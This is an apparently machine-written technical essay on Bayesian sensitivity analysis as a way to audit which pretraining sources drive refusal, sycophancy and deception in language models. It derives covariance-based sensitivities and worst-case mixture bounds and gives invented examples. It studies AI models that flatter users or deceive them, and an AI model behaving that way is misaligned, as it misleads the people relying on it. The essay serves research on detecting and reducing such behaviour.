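# Using Bayesian sensitivity analysis to find which training data drives refusal, sycophancy and deception in language models

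## Training data, model behaviour and the question an audit asks

Bayesian sensitivity analysis measures how much a statistical conclusion changes when the assumptions or data behind it change slightly. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to neural networks, where it measures how a network's behaviour depends on its training data. For language models, this offers a way to find which training data makes a model refuse requests, flatter users or deceive them, without training a new model to test every guess.

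Suppose a developer trains a model on web pages, scientific papers, code, mathematics and forum discussions, and the model tends to agree with users who state wrong opinions. The developer suspects the forums and a colleague suspects the web pages. They could test this by training the model five more times, each time with slightly more of one source, and measuring how often it agrees with wrong opinions after each run. But this developer can't afford even one more run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of one fully open model with 32 billion parameters at about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, five more runs would take 280 days and cost nearly $14 million, before repeating any of them to rule out chance.

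Let p_k be the share of the training mixture that comes from source k, so that the five shares add up to one. Let φ be a behaviour score, such as the percentage of a fixed set of prompts on which the model endorses a user's false claim. The audit's question is which small change to the shares moves φ the most, and by how much.

The question about a "small" change in the mixture has no definite answer until the auditor says how to measure the distance between two mixtures. *SwaFlow* (2026) lists the shares in Dolma 3 Mix, the pretraining mixture of the Olmo 3 models: 76.07% web text, 13.57% scientific PDFs, 6.89% code, 2.56% mathematics, 0.86% papers from a preprint server and 0.04% Wikipedia. One extra percentage point of web text enlarges the web portion by about 1.3%, while one extra point of Wikipedia multiplies its portion by 26. In a run of two trillion tokens (word fragments), the 2.7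 billion tokens of Wikipedia would then have to repeat almost eight times, and Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

### From text to behaviour

A language model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, with further stages in some pipelines.

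Refusal means declining to help with a request, which is a safety behaviour when the request is harmful and a nuisance otherwise. Yang and colleagues define sycophancy as the tendency to flatter and affirm a user's beliefs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) labels a reply in its training data as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim, since agreeing with a user who is right is honest. Deception is harder to define. A working definition is output that leads the user to a false belief even though the model can produce the correct answer, for instance when asked the same question in a neutral setting. Scoring deception therefore requires evidence of what the model can answer, which a single transcript does not supply.

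Each behaviour needs its own score and audit, because a source of training data that drives one behaviour may not affect another. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports an intervention that reduced sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 models without consistently improving their refusal of harmful requests.

Most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured in three open models was present before preference training. They tested the models on three benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons the model fresh from supervised fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results count against the common view that preference training installs sycophancy because human raters reward agreement. If preference training were the only source, auditing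 the pretraining mixture for sycophancy would be a waste of effort. Fine-tuning can also add sycophancy, however, so pretraining does not explain all of it. On a benchmark of social flattery, SmolLM3's score rose from 41.2% before fine-tuning to 76.6% after it. On a benchmark where users push back against correct answers, all three models scored higher before fine-tuning than after.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from 30 open training histories. The models usually yielded to users already before post-training, and the training data seemed to determine when this behaviour developed. Huang and Cai measured how much more often a model dropped its verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within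 2,000 training steps, just as instruction-style text entered the mixture. Apertus, another model, showed little of the behaviour until supervised fine-tuning.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of sycophancy in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every pretrained model they tested already deferred to a claim in the prompt, but dropping an answer after a bare objection mostly appeared with post-training. The second finding seems to conflict with Huang and Cai's. One possible reason is that Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer for it, while Yao and colleagues let the model give its own.

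Changing the pretraining data is therefore a plausible way to change some of these behaviours, though it affects some scores more than others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%. More safety examples made the models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) but barely changed the scores for broader values, which depended mainly on pretraining.

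### A distribution over networks

Training the same network twice on the same data, but with different random starting weights, produces two models with different final weights and slightly different behaviour. "The effect of the forums on the model" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which trained model we mean.

Bayesian statistics deals with this by working with a probability distribution over all possible weights w. The prior, π(w), says how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. It might favour small weights, for example. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data. Because the loss L(w) is an average negative log-probability, the likelihood of n training examples is exp(−nL(w)). Multiplying the two and rescaling the result so that it totals one gives the posterior. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities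 and Patterning*, write it with one extra dial, the inverse temperature β:

posterior(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) · π(w)

At β = 1 this is ordinary Bayes' theorem. A smaller β flattens the distribution, and a larger nβ concentrates it on weights with low loss.

The posterior gives most of its probability to networks that predict the training data well, so it can model "the networks this data could have produced". The behaviour score becomes the posterior average of φ(w), which doesn't depend on the luck of a single training run. This average has a derivative with respect to the data distribution, which turns the audit question into a calculus problem. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give this derivative as their practical reason for using posterior averages. Their more ambitious reason is that they think the way a network computes its answers is reflected in how the loss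 varies around the trained weights, which the score at a single point would miss.

However, the posterior is a stand-in for real training, which follows the slope of the loss downhill from one starting point and then stops. Elliott and Murfet's derivation does not show that such a run draws its weights from the posterior. Only experiments can show whether a posterior average predicts the behaviour of a retrained network.

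### Rates of change and full ranges

Robust Bayesian statistics studies how much conclusions shift when the prior, the likelihood or the data change. It originally focused on the prior. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, point out that two practitioners may hold irreconcilable prior beliefs, or may be unable to express their beliefs as a formal distribution. The disagreement does little harm if every reasonable prior leads to much the same conclusion.

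Changing the training mixture changes the likelihood but not the prior, because different text gives a different loss. According to *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024), researchers have paid much less attention to changes in the likelihood than to changes in the prior. The basic derivative formula covers both.

Global analysis fixes a set of inputs and finds the full range of answers over that set. The developer's set might contain every mixture in which no share moves by more than five percentage points. The analysis would then find the lowest and highest average flattery scores those mixtures can produce. An auditor would ideally want this range, but Giordano and colleagues describe calculating it as intractable or difficult outside special cases. *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models* (2013) also calls the global approach impractical, and the models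 it studies are tiny compared with a language model.

Local analysis measures only the rate of change at the current input. If q is the current data distribution and q' is another, such as pure forum text, then moving a fraction h of the data from q to q' gives the mixture (1−h)q + hq'. The local sensitivity is the derivative of the average behaviour score at h = 0. It equals, up to a known factor, a covariance under the current posterior, so an auditor can estimate it without retraining.

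A derivative taken at the current mixture can miss an abrupt change further away, as an invented example shows. Suppose the average flattery score is 40%, and each percentage point of data moved to forum text raises it by 0.5 points at the current mixture. Extrapolating from the derivative gives a score of 42.5% for a shift of five points. But suppose that beyond four points the data begin to favour a quite different kind of network, a separate mode of the posterior, and the score jumps to 55%. The derivative was correct at the current mixture, but it would take a global analysis of shifts up to five points to find the jump.

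Giordano and colleagues distinguish "sensitivity", which can be computed, from "robustness", a judgement that also depends on how much change is too much. Even with a perfect calculation, the developer would still have to decide whether 2.5 extra points of flattery are acceptable.

### Three claims an audit can make

An audit result is a claim about how a model would behave if it had been trained on different data, and the only direct way to check it is to train that model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) therefore treats retraining without the data in question as the ground-truth definition of influence. The linear datamodeling score, a common test in the field, checks whether a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). That can take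 hundreds of training runs, according to *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for such work, so nobody does it with a large model. Some researchers work with small models instead. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built an artificial language and pretrained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on it from scratch, so that they could control the pretraining data completely.

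How much retraining evidence an audit needs depends on what it claims.

An audit can rank sources by their effect on a behaviour, for example by finding that adding forum text raises flattery more than adding code does. Such a ranking can be right even if every predicted effect size is wrong. Another way to get a ranking is to train many tiny models on different mixtures and fit a regression. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) did this with 288 kinds of web text. A linear fit to models of 30 million parameters predicted the order of results for models two to three times larger, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. However, their targets were capability benchmarks and prediction loss. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) warns that small substitutes only approximate the main model's response to a mixture, and Ettinger and colleagues note that small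 models can score at chance on some tasks. If a tiny model shows no sign of deception on any mixture, the regression cannot rank sources by their effect on deception.

A ranking also depends on how the auditor divides up the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that synthetic documents about how AI systems should behave improved alignment scores substantially more than fiction featuring admirable AI characters. An auditor who had grouped both as "positive text about AI" would have missed the difference.

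**A predicted size**, such as "five more points of forum text will raise flattery by 2.5 points", requires stronger assumptions. The posterior has to be a fair model of training, the estimate of the derivative has to be accurate, and the response has to stay close to a straight line over the whole shift. The retraining test is simple to describe. Auditors train on the new mixture, ideally several times with different random seeds, and compare the measured change with the forecast.

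An auditor may want a guarantee that no nearby mixture is much worse, such as "No mixture within five points of this one raises flattery by more than three points." Retraining the model on a finite number of mixtures cannot establish this, although one counterexample would refute it. The neighbourhood contains infinitely many mixtures, and a bad one may lie between those the auditor tried. The guarantee needs a mathematical bound whose assumptions hold for the actual network. A derivative at one point is not enough on its own, because the claim is global and covers every mixture in the neighbourhood.

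The derivative is well founded, and versions of the theorem behind it go back at least to 1986. Wang and colleagues used it to reweight the preference pairs used to train a reward model, a network that scores answers for use in post-training, and accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark rose by 14.2 percentage points. They describe this as the first use of their method beyond small models and synthetic tasks. No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to have run the same audit on a language model's pretraining mixture and checked the result by retraining. For now, the developer could use the derivative to decide which source to test first, but not to certify that the mixture is safe.

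## How a small change in the data moves an average over models

The proof that local sensitivity equals a posterior covariance takes a few lines of calculus.

A network's loss is an average over examples, so its loss on a mixture is the same mixture of its losses on the parts. Let L(w) be the loss of weights w on the current data q, and L_add(w) their loss on the added data q', here forum text. After a mixture shift of size h, the new loss is

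L_h(w) = (1−h)L(w) + hL_add(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w)

where ΔL(w) = L_add(w) − L(w) is the loss difference. It is positive for a network that predicts forum text worse than it predicts the current mixture, and negative for a network that predicts forum text better. Putting the new loss into the posterior gives

posterior_h(w) = exp(−nβL(w) − nβhΔL(w)) · π(w) / Z(h)

Z(h) is the integral of the numerator over all weights, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The average behaviour score is N(h)/Z(h), where N(h) is the same integral with the integrand multiplied by φ(w).

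Both integrals depend on h only through the exponential, and differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβΔL(w). Let angle brackets stand for averages under the current posterior, at h = 0. Then the derivative of N, divided by Z, is −nβ⟨φΔL⟩, and the derivative of Z, divided by Z, is −nβ⟨ΔL⟩. The quotient rule combines them:

d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ + nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ = −nβ Cov[φ, ΔL]

The only step that needs care is differentiating inside an integral. Giordano and colleagues justify it by requiring that integrable functions bound the integrand and its derivative. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume in *Structural Inference* that the weights lie in a closed, bounded region. Neither condition requires a bell-shaped posterior. The proof also never differentiates the score φ with respect to the weights, so φ can be a count, such as the number of prompts a model refuses, which jumps between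 whole numbers as the weights change.

### What the covariance measures

A hypothetical posterior over four networks illustrates the identity. Each network has a probability of 25%, nβ is 500, and forum text replaces 5% of the data.

| Network | Flattery score | ΔL on forum text | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | +0.02 | 14.3% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 23.5% |
| C | 40% | 0 | 23.5% |
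| D | 50% | −0.02 | 38.7% |

The average flattery score starts at 40%. The covariance of the score and ΔL is −0.1, so the derivative is 50 points for a complete move to forum text, or 0.5 points for each percentage point of data moved. If five percentage points of the data move to forum text, the derivative predicts an average score of 42.5%. Averaging the four scores with the new probabilities gives 42.45%.

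The shift moves probability from network A, which predicts forum text badly, to network D, which predicts it well. The average score rises because the networks that gain probability also flatter more, not because any network changes its behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which networks with an above-average loss difference lose probability and the average score changes only if the score varies with that difference.

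Suppose instead that A and D each have a flattery score of 40%, B has 30% and C has 50%. The probabilities shift as before, but the average stays at 40%, because how well a network predicts forum text is no longer correlated with how much it flatters.

The average value of ΔL has no effect either. If all four networks predicted forum text equally badly, the extra loss would multiply every probability by the same factor, and rescaling would cancel that factor. A source can therefore be very hard to predict and still have no first-order effect on behaviour, so an auditor who looks for influential data by finding the text with the highest loss is using the wrong measure.

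### From changes of prior to changes of data

Statisticians first worked out these derivatives for changes in the prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) studied how fast the whole posterior moves when the prior changes. Several researchers, including Ruggeri and Wasserman (1993), derived the rate for a single posterior average. Gustafson (1996) wrote this rate as a covariance in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*. Adding a small amount of another density u to the prior π changes the average of φ at the rate Cov[φ, u/π].

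For a mixture of two priors, Gustafson shows that the same rate equals (m'/m)(r' − r), where r and r' are the posterior averages of φ under the original and alternative priors, and m and m' are the probabilities those priors give to the observed data. An alternative prior therefore has a large effect if it leads to a different posterior average and also makes the observed data probable. It has little effect if it makes the data nearly impossible, even when its posterior average is very different.

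Changing the data and changing the prior both multiply the posterior density at each w by some factor and then rescale the result. *Local Influence on Posterior Distributions under Multiplicative Modes of Perturbation* (van der Linde, 2007) uses this to treat new priors, reweighted observations and deleted observations in one framework. Deleting an observation multiplies the density at w by the reciprocal of the observation's probability under w, and the logarithm of that factor is the loss on the observation.

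To apply this to a training set, give each example i a weight ρ_i that normally equals one. The posterior becomes proportional to exp(−βΣρ_iℓ_i(w)) · π(w), where ℓ_i(w) is the loss on example i. The same quotient rule gives the effect of raising one weight:

d⟨φ⟩/dρ_i = −β Cov[φ, ℓ_i]

The factor is β rather than nβ because one example is only 1/n of the data. *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)* (Giordano, Liu et al., 2023) points out that a weight of zero removes an example and a weight of two duplicates it. The derivative at a weight of one therefore gives a first-order estimate of the effect of either change.

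The 2018 theorem of Giordano and colleagues covers all of these cases. If a setting α changes the logarithm of the posterior smoothly, the derivative of ⟨φ⟩ with respect to α is the covariance of φ with the derivative of that logarithm. They mostly used the theorem to compute covariances by differentiating averages, because their fast approximations to a posterior gave accurate averages but poor covariances. In their experiments, this method was more than ten times faster than drawing samples.

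Baker and colleagues brought the identity to language models in 2025, using a transformer with 3 million parameters and shifts in the data towards sources such as GitHub code and legal text. They borrowed the name "susceptibility" from physics, where it describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field. Physicists have long used the same covariance formula to estimate such responses from random fluctuations with the field switched off. Baker and colleagues did not measure refusal or flattery. They wanted to find structure inside the network, so their φ measured how much individual parts of the network contributed to its loss.

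Later work changed what φ measures or what h controls. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the data-weight version, with the loss on a chosen query as φ. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) lets h be a physical quantity, such as the density of occupied sites on a lattice. The identity still holds, with ΔL replaced by the derivative of the loss with respect to that quantity.

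In their 2023 rejoinder, Giordano and colleagues argue that such derivatives are usually easy to compute. They say the hard part is showing that the derivatives are useful, above all that they extrapolate well to changes of a realistic size.

### From single examples to whole sources

The loss on forum text is the average of the losses on individual forum posts. Covariance is linear, which means that the covariance of φ with an average is the average of the covariances. The effect of moving data towards a source is therefore the average effect of moving data towards its examples:

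−nβ Cov[φ, ΔL] = average over examples z in q' of −nβ Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L]

An auditor draws one set of networks from the current posterior and records each network's behaviour score and its loss on every example of interest. The auditor uses these records to estimate each example's effect on the behaviour. Averaging these effects over a group of examples, such as all forum posts or the posts from one forum, gives the effect of that group. The auditor can reuse the same networks to answer new questions about the mixture, and only has to score them on a new behaviour to study it.

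Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their data sets and found that the values for single tokens explained differences between the values for whole data sets. This check is useful because the theorem guarantees agreement only for exact averages, not for estimates from a limited number of samples.

Averaging over a source can also mislead an auditor. If half of the forum posts strongly raise flattery and the other half strongly lower it, the forums' overall effect is close to zero. The auditor would conclude that the forums have little effect on flattery, although removing the posts that raise it could be the most effective change available. Estimating the effect of each example reveals such splits, but these estimates are noisier.

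An auditor can also reweight the data without dividing it into sources. Hitchcock and colleagues suggest choosing a number ψ(x) that describes each data point and multiplying the point's probability by exp(hψ(x)). The covariance of ψ and the loss across the data then replaces the loss difference. They used this method for simulations of granular materials. For text, ψ could be a classifier's rating of how flattering a passage is, and the derivative would estimate the effect of making the whole training set slightly more flattering, whichever sources the flattery came from.

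### Keeping the amount of data fixed

Raising the weight of one example changes the composition of the data and increases the total amount. The larger total concentrates the posterior a little more on networks with low loss. A developer with a fixed training budget cares only about the change in composition, because every extra token of forum text displaces a token of something else.

Elliott and Murfet separate the two effects by allowing only weight changes that sum to zero. If example i gets weight 1 + s_i, the average score changes by −βΣs_i Cov[φ, ℓ_i]. Subtracting the average loss L_n from every ℓ_i leaves this total unchanged because the s_i sum to zero. The centred value, −β Cov[φ, ℓ_i − L_n], is the effect of giving example i more weight while taking that weight evenly from the whole data set.

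The same subtraction works for sources. The numbers below are invented, and the effects are in points of flattery per percentage point of data.

| Source | Current share | Effect before centring | Effect after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 60% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Code | 10% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Forums | 10% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

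The average of the uncentred effects, weighted by the current shares, is 0.2. This is the effect of adding more data of the same composition, and centring subtracts it from every row. Web pages raise flattery by the same amount as the current mixture, so a small move towards pure web text does not change flattery, even though web pages looked harmful before centring.

The effect of any small swap is the difference between two rows. Moving one percentage point from code to forums raises flattery by 0.7 points, and moving one point from web pages to forums raises it by 0.5. The result is the same with either column, because the subtracted amount cancels. For any small change to the five-source mixture, the predicted change in flattery is the sum over the five sources of δ_k times the effect of source k, where δ_k is the change in source k's share and the changes add up to zero.

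Centred effects always average to zero over the current data, so if some examples push a score up, others must push it down, even in an excellent training set. A positive effect means only that an example raises the score more than the current mixture does. The example isn't necessarily bad in itself, and the sign of its effect can change if the developer changes the rest of the mixture.

### A case with an exact answer

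A simple model shows how accurate the derivative can be and how it can fail. The model has a single weight w, with a flat prior, and predicts w for every data point. Its loss on a point x is (x − w)²/2. The current data have mean 0, and the added data have mean m and the same variance.

Apart from a constant, the loss on the current data is w²/2 and the loss on the added data is (w − m)²/2. The loss difference is m²/2 − mw. Substituting it into the posterior and completing the square gives

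posterior_h(w) ∝ exp(−nβ(w − hm)²/2)

This is a normal distribution with mean hm and variance 1/(nβ). If the score is w itself, its average is hm, and the derivative of that average with respect to h is m. The covariance formula gives the same result, since −nβ Cov[w, m²/2 − mw] = nβ · m · Var(w) = m. The average is linear in h, so the derivative predicts the effect of any shift exactly, even replacing all the data.

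Now let the score be w². Its average is h²m² + 1/(nβ), whose derivative, 2hm², is zero at h = 0. The covariance is zero too, because the posterior is symmetric about zero and the contributions from positive and negative values of w cancel. The derivative therefore gives an estimated change of zero, but with m = 3 and nβ = 100, moving 10% of the data raises the average of w² from 0.01 to 0.10.

A zero sensitivity therefore does not show that changing the mixture is safe. In this example, the current mixture minimizes the score, and adding data with a mean of 3 or −3 would raise it equally. The same can happen in a real audit if a developer has already adjusted the shares to minimize flattery and no share has reached zero. The derivative is then zero for every small swap between sources, so an auditor would find no sensitivity even though any change to the mixture would increase flattery or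 leave it unchanged.

Giordano and colleagues describe a similar trap. Some statisticians measure influence by the distance between the old posterior and the new one. That distance is smallest, at zero, when nothing has changed, so its first derivative is always zero and only the second derivative is informative. The same posterior samples can supply it, since applying the covariance formula twice gives

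d²⟨φ⟩/dh² = (nβ)² ⟨(φ − ⟨φ⟩)(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩)²⟩

For the score w², this gives the correct value, 2m². However, the formula multiplies three fluctuating quantities instead of the covariance's two, so estimating it well usually takes many more samples.

Elliott and Murfet prove that if the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction around it, then −nβ Cov[φ, ΔL] approaches the classical influence function as nβ grows. The classical formula is the slope of φ at the minimum times the slope of ΔL there, divided by the curvature of the loss, with the sign reversed. In the one-weight model with φ = w, the slopes are 1 and −m and the curvature is 1, which gives m again. For φ = w², the slope at the minimum is zero, so the classical formula also misses the change.

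With many weights, the classical formula adds up one such term for each direction, and dividing by the curvature makes the flattest directions count most. A network can change along these directions without predicting its training data much worse. If a behaviour varies along them, a small amount of new data can shift it a lot. Typical neural networks have directions in which the loss is completely flat, so the classical formula divides by zero, but the covariance still exists.

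### Comparing one behaviour with another

Suppose an audit finds that each additional percentage point of forum text raises flattery by 0.5 points and refusal by 0.1 points. Flattery may not be five times as sensitive as refusal, because the two scores come from different prompts and scoring rules, and one may vary far more than the other among networks that fit the data equally well.

In 1995, Ruggeri and Wasserman suggested dividing the sensitivity by the posterior standard deviation of the score. Gustafson gives two reasons to do this. First, the result doesn't depend on the units of the score, so switching from percentages to a ten-point scale doesn't change it. Second, it compares the uncertainty from the choice of prior with the uncertainty that would remain if everyone agreed on the prior. If the uncertainty from the choice of prior is much smaller, that choice hardly matters. The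 same comparison works for a choice of training mixture.

If flattery has a standard deviation of 10 points across the posterior and refusal has one of 1 point, the scaled sensitivities are 0.05 and 0.1, so refusal is the more sensitive of the two after scaling. Provided that retrained models vary about as much as networks drawn from the posterior, the behavior with the higher scaled sensitivity needs fewer runs in a retraining test. A five-point shift would raise flattery by 2.5 points, and the developer would need 128 training runs on each mixture for that difference to reach twice its standard error. The same shift would raise refusal by only half a point, but 32 runs on each mixture would be enough.

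A 2.5-point rise in flattery affects users equally whether the standard deviation is 10 points or 1, so scaling does not show which behaviour matters more. The scaled figure also depends on nβ, which the auditor often chooses. In the one-weight model, the standard deviation is 1/√(nβ), so the scaled sensitivity is m√(nβ). This grows without limit as nβ increases, although the derivative stays at m. Scaled figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same posterior.

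Baker and colleagues warn against reading much into the relative size of susceptibilities for different shifts, because a full move to one source may be a far bigger change than a full move to another. Kreer and colleagues divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the example's loss and the score, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1. This stops examples with highly variable losses from dominating a ranking, but it discards the size of the effect, so a source can have a correlation near 1 and still barely move the behaviour.

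Since no correlation exceeds 1, the scaled sensitivity of any behaviour is at most nβ times the standard deviation of ΔL. Van der Linde's measure of how far a change moves the whole posterior is the variance of the logarithm of the perturbation, which for a mixture shift is the square of this limit. An auditor can compute the limit before writing any tests for flattery or deception. If it is very small for some source, a slight increase in that source cannot move any behaviour score by more than a small fraction of that score's standard deviation, even for a behaviour nobody has thought to measure.

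## Finding the most damaging small change in the mixture

An auditor can use the covariance formula to predict the effect of any one shift, such as replacing some code data with forum data. To find the most damaging shift, the auditor has to compare every small change to the mixture, including changes to several sources at once. The auditor can find different sources to be the most damaging under two sensible definitions of a small change.

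### Measuring the size of a change

The change moves source k's share of the mixture from p_k to p_k(1 + u_k), where u_k is the relative change. A u_k of 0.1 means 10% more of that source. The new shares add up to one only if the sum of p_k u_k is zero.

The most common neighbourhood in robust statistics is ε-contamination. It contains every mixture of the form (1−ε)p + εq, where p is the current distribution and q can be any distribution, so it caps the size of a mixture shift at ε but doesn't restrict the added data. With ε = 0.01, Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 mixture could rise by a full percentage point, to 26 times its current size.

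A density-ratio neighbourhood limits relative changes instead. Two distributions lie within distance c of each other if the ratio of their densities varies by no more than a factor of e^c from one point to another. Gustafson restates this as a limit on odds, which for any event can differ between the two distributions by at most that factor. A 10% cap on the relative change of every source is a neighbourhood of this type. Under that cap, Wikipedia's share could rise only from 0.04% to 0.044%. Web text could lose at most 2.4 percentage points, because each of the other sources could grow by only 10%.

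Gustafson connected these extremes with a family of neighbourhoods, which measure the size of a change by an L^p norm:

size = (Σ p_k |u_k|^p)^(1/p)

Here p without a subscript is an exponent of at least 1. At p = 2, the size is the root-mean-square relative change, weighted by each source's share. Gustafson's formula uses the prior density instead of the shares, and his perturbations only add density before rescaling. In that setting, p = 1 gives exactly the ε-contamination neighbourhood and p = ∞ gives the density-ratio neighbourhood. For a fixed budget, a larger p gives a smaller neighbourhood because it penalises big relative changes to small sources more heavily.

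### The worst case as a norm

Let s_k be the centred sensitivity of source k. Since the share of source k changes by p_k u_k, the predicted change in the behaviour score is Σ p_k u_k s_k. The auditor doesn't have to try millions of mixtures to find the largest value of this sum. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, gives

largest change = budget × (Σ p_k |s_k|^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

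The factor that multiplies the budget is a norm of the sensitivities, the dual of the norm that measures the change. Gustafson proved the corresponding result for priors. His perturbations are never negative, so he computes one norm for the parameter values that raise the posterior average and another for those that lower it, and keeps the larger. A source's share of the mixture can go up or down, so a single norm includes every source.

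The exponent p also determines the worst mixture. At p = 2, each source changes in proportion to its sensitivity. At p = ∞, every source with a nonzero sensitivity changes by the full permitted percentage, up if it raises the score and down if it lowers it. Under contamination, all the new data come from the most harmful source.

The formula is exact only if the shares still add up to one after the worst changes. When p = 2 they always do, because the centred sensitivities average to zero over the current mixture. For other exponents, the auditor has to check this condition or add it as a constraint.

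### A mixture with five sources

The numbers in this example are invented. The behaviour score is the percentage of test prompts on which a model deceives the user, and the sensitivities are in points of that score per percentage point of data. "AI fiction" means stories about AI systems. The last three columns show how many points each source contributes to the worst case, with a different definition of a small change in each column.

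| Source | Share | Centred sensitivity | Root-mean-square change of at most 10% | Every change at most 10% | 1% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 20% | −0.5 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Books | 10% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Forums | 9% | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| AI fiction | 1% | 2.6 | 1.72 | 0.26 | 2.57 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.92 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

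A root-mean-square limit of 10% means that Σ p_k u_k² is at most 0.01. The dual norm is the square root of Σ p_k s_k², or 0.392, so the worst change produces a rise of 0.1 × 0.392 = 0.039, or 3.9 points. AI fiction contributes most to this rise. Its share grows by two thirds, from 1% to about 1.66%, while code falls from 20% to 17.5%.

If no source's share of the mixture can change by more than 10% of its current value, the worst case raises the deception score by 2 points. Code makes up a fifth of the mixture and lowers the deception score, so cutting it by 10% accounts for half of that rise. The score is highly sensitive to AI fiction, but AI fiction can grow to only 1.1% of the data, which is too little to have much effect.

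With ε = 0.01, the most damaging contamination adds only AI fiction, whose share nearly doubles to 1.99%. The score rises by 0.01 × 2.6 = 0.026, or 2.6 points. This mixture uses almost all of the root-mean-square budget, with Σ p_k u_k² at 0.0099, but raises the score by a third less than the worst mixture within that budget because it barely changes the shares of code and forums.

Contamination takes the displaced data evenly from the whole mixture. Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, points out that contamination allows a narrower class of changes than a limit on total variation, which restricts only how much probability moves. Under that limit, an auditor could move the whole percentage point from code to AI fiction, which would raise deception by 3.1 points.

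Whether the developer should worry first about AI fiction or about code therefore depends on the neighbourhood as well as the sensitivities. The auditor has to justify the choice of neighbourhood by how the mixture might change in practice. If the developer is about to license a large collection of science fiction, a tiny source could easily double, and contamination is the natural model. If a revised quality filter might keep slightly more or less of every source, a cap on relative changes is more realistic. Gustafson preferred p = 2 for priors but admits that this root-mean-square limit is harder to interpret, and suggests judging the size of such a neighbourhood by comparing it with the contamination and density-ratio neighbourhoods.

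The worst case, like a ranking, depends on how the auditor divides the data. If the auditor had filed AI fiction under books, the combined source would have 11% of the data and a sensitivity of 0.42, the root-mean-square worst case would fall from 3.9 points to 3.2, and code would become the largest contributor. At p = 2, merging sources can never raise the worst case and usually lowers it, because the sum no longer includes differences within the merged source. A low worst case from a coarse division is therefore weak evidence of safety.

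### Why a free search over priors fails

For a neural network, the classical search over priors would consider every prior over the weights that is close to the current one. Gustafson's work on large samples shows why this search gives useless answers.

Gustafson showed that with d parameters and n observations, the worst-case derivative of a posterior average scales as n^((d/p − 1)/2). With one parameter and p = 2, it shrinks as n^(−1/4), so more data makes the prior matter less, as it should. With one parameter and p = 1, it does not shrink at all. With ten parameters and p = 2, it grows as n², so doubling the data makes the result four times as sensitive to the prior. The derivative shrinks to zero with more data only if p exceeds d. For a network with a billion weights, p would have to exceed a billion, which in practice means using the density-ratio neighbourhood.

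The theorem assumes a likelihood with a well-curved peak, which typical networks don't have, so we can't take the exponent literally for a language model. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on that assumption, because a prior over a huge space puts very little probability on networks that fit the data. If a perturbation can put even 1% of the prior on one well-fitting network, that network can dominate the posterior.

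An exact formula for contaminated priors, which Sprungk quotes from earlier work on robustness, shows how far a small change to the prior can move the posterior. Suppose that 5% of the posterior probability lies on networks that often deceive users, and that the best of them fits the data as well as the best honest network. Let Z be the average likelihood under the prior, on a scale where the best-fitting network has a likelihood of one. If Z is 0.001, contaminating 1% of the prior can move the probability of a deceptive network from 5% to anywhere between 0.5% and 91%. These inputs are invented, but Z would be far smaller for a real network. As Z shrinks, the range approaches 0% to 100%, so the auditor would learn only that some prior favours deception.

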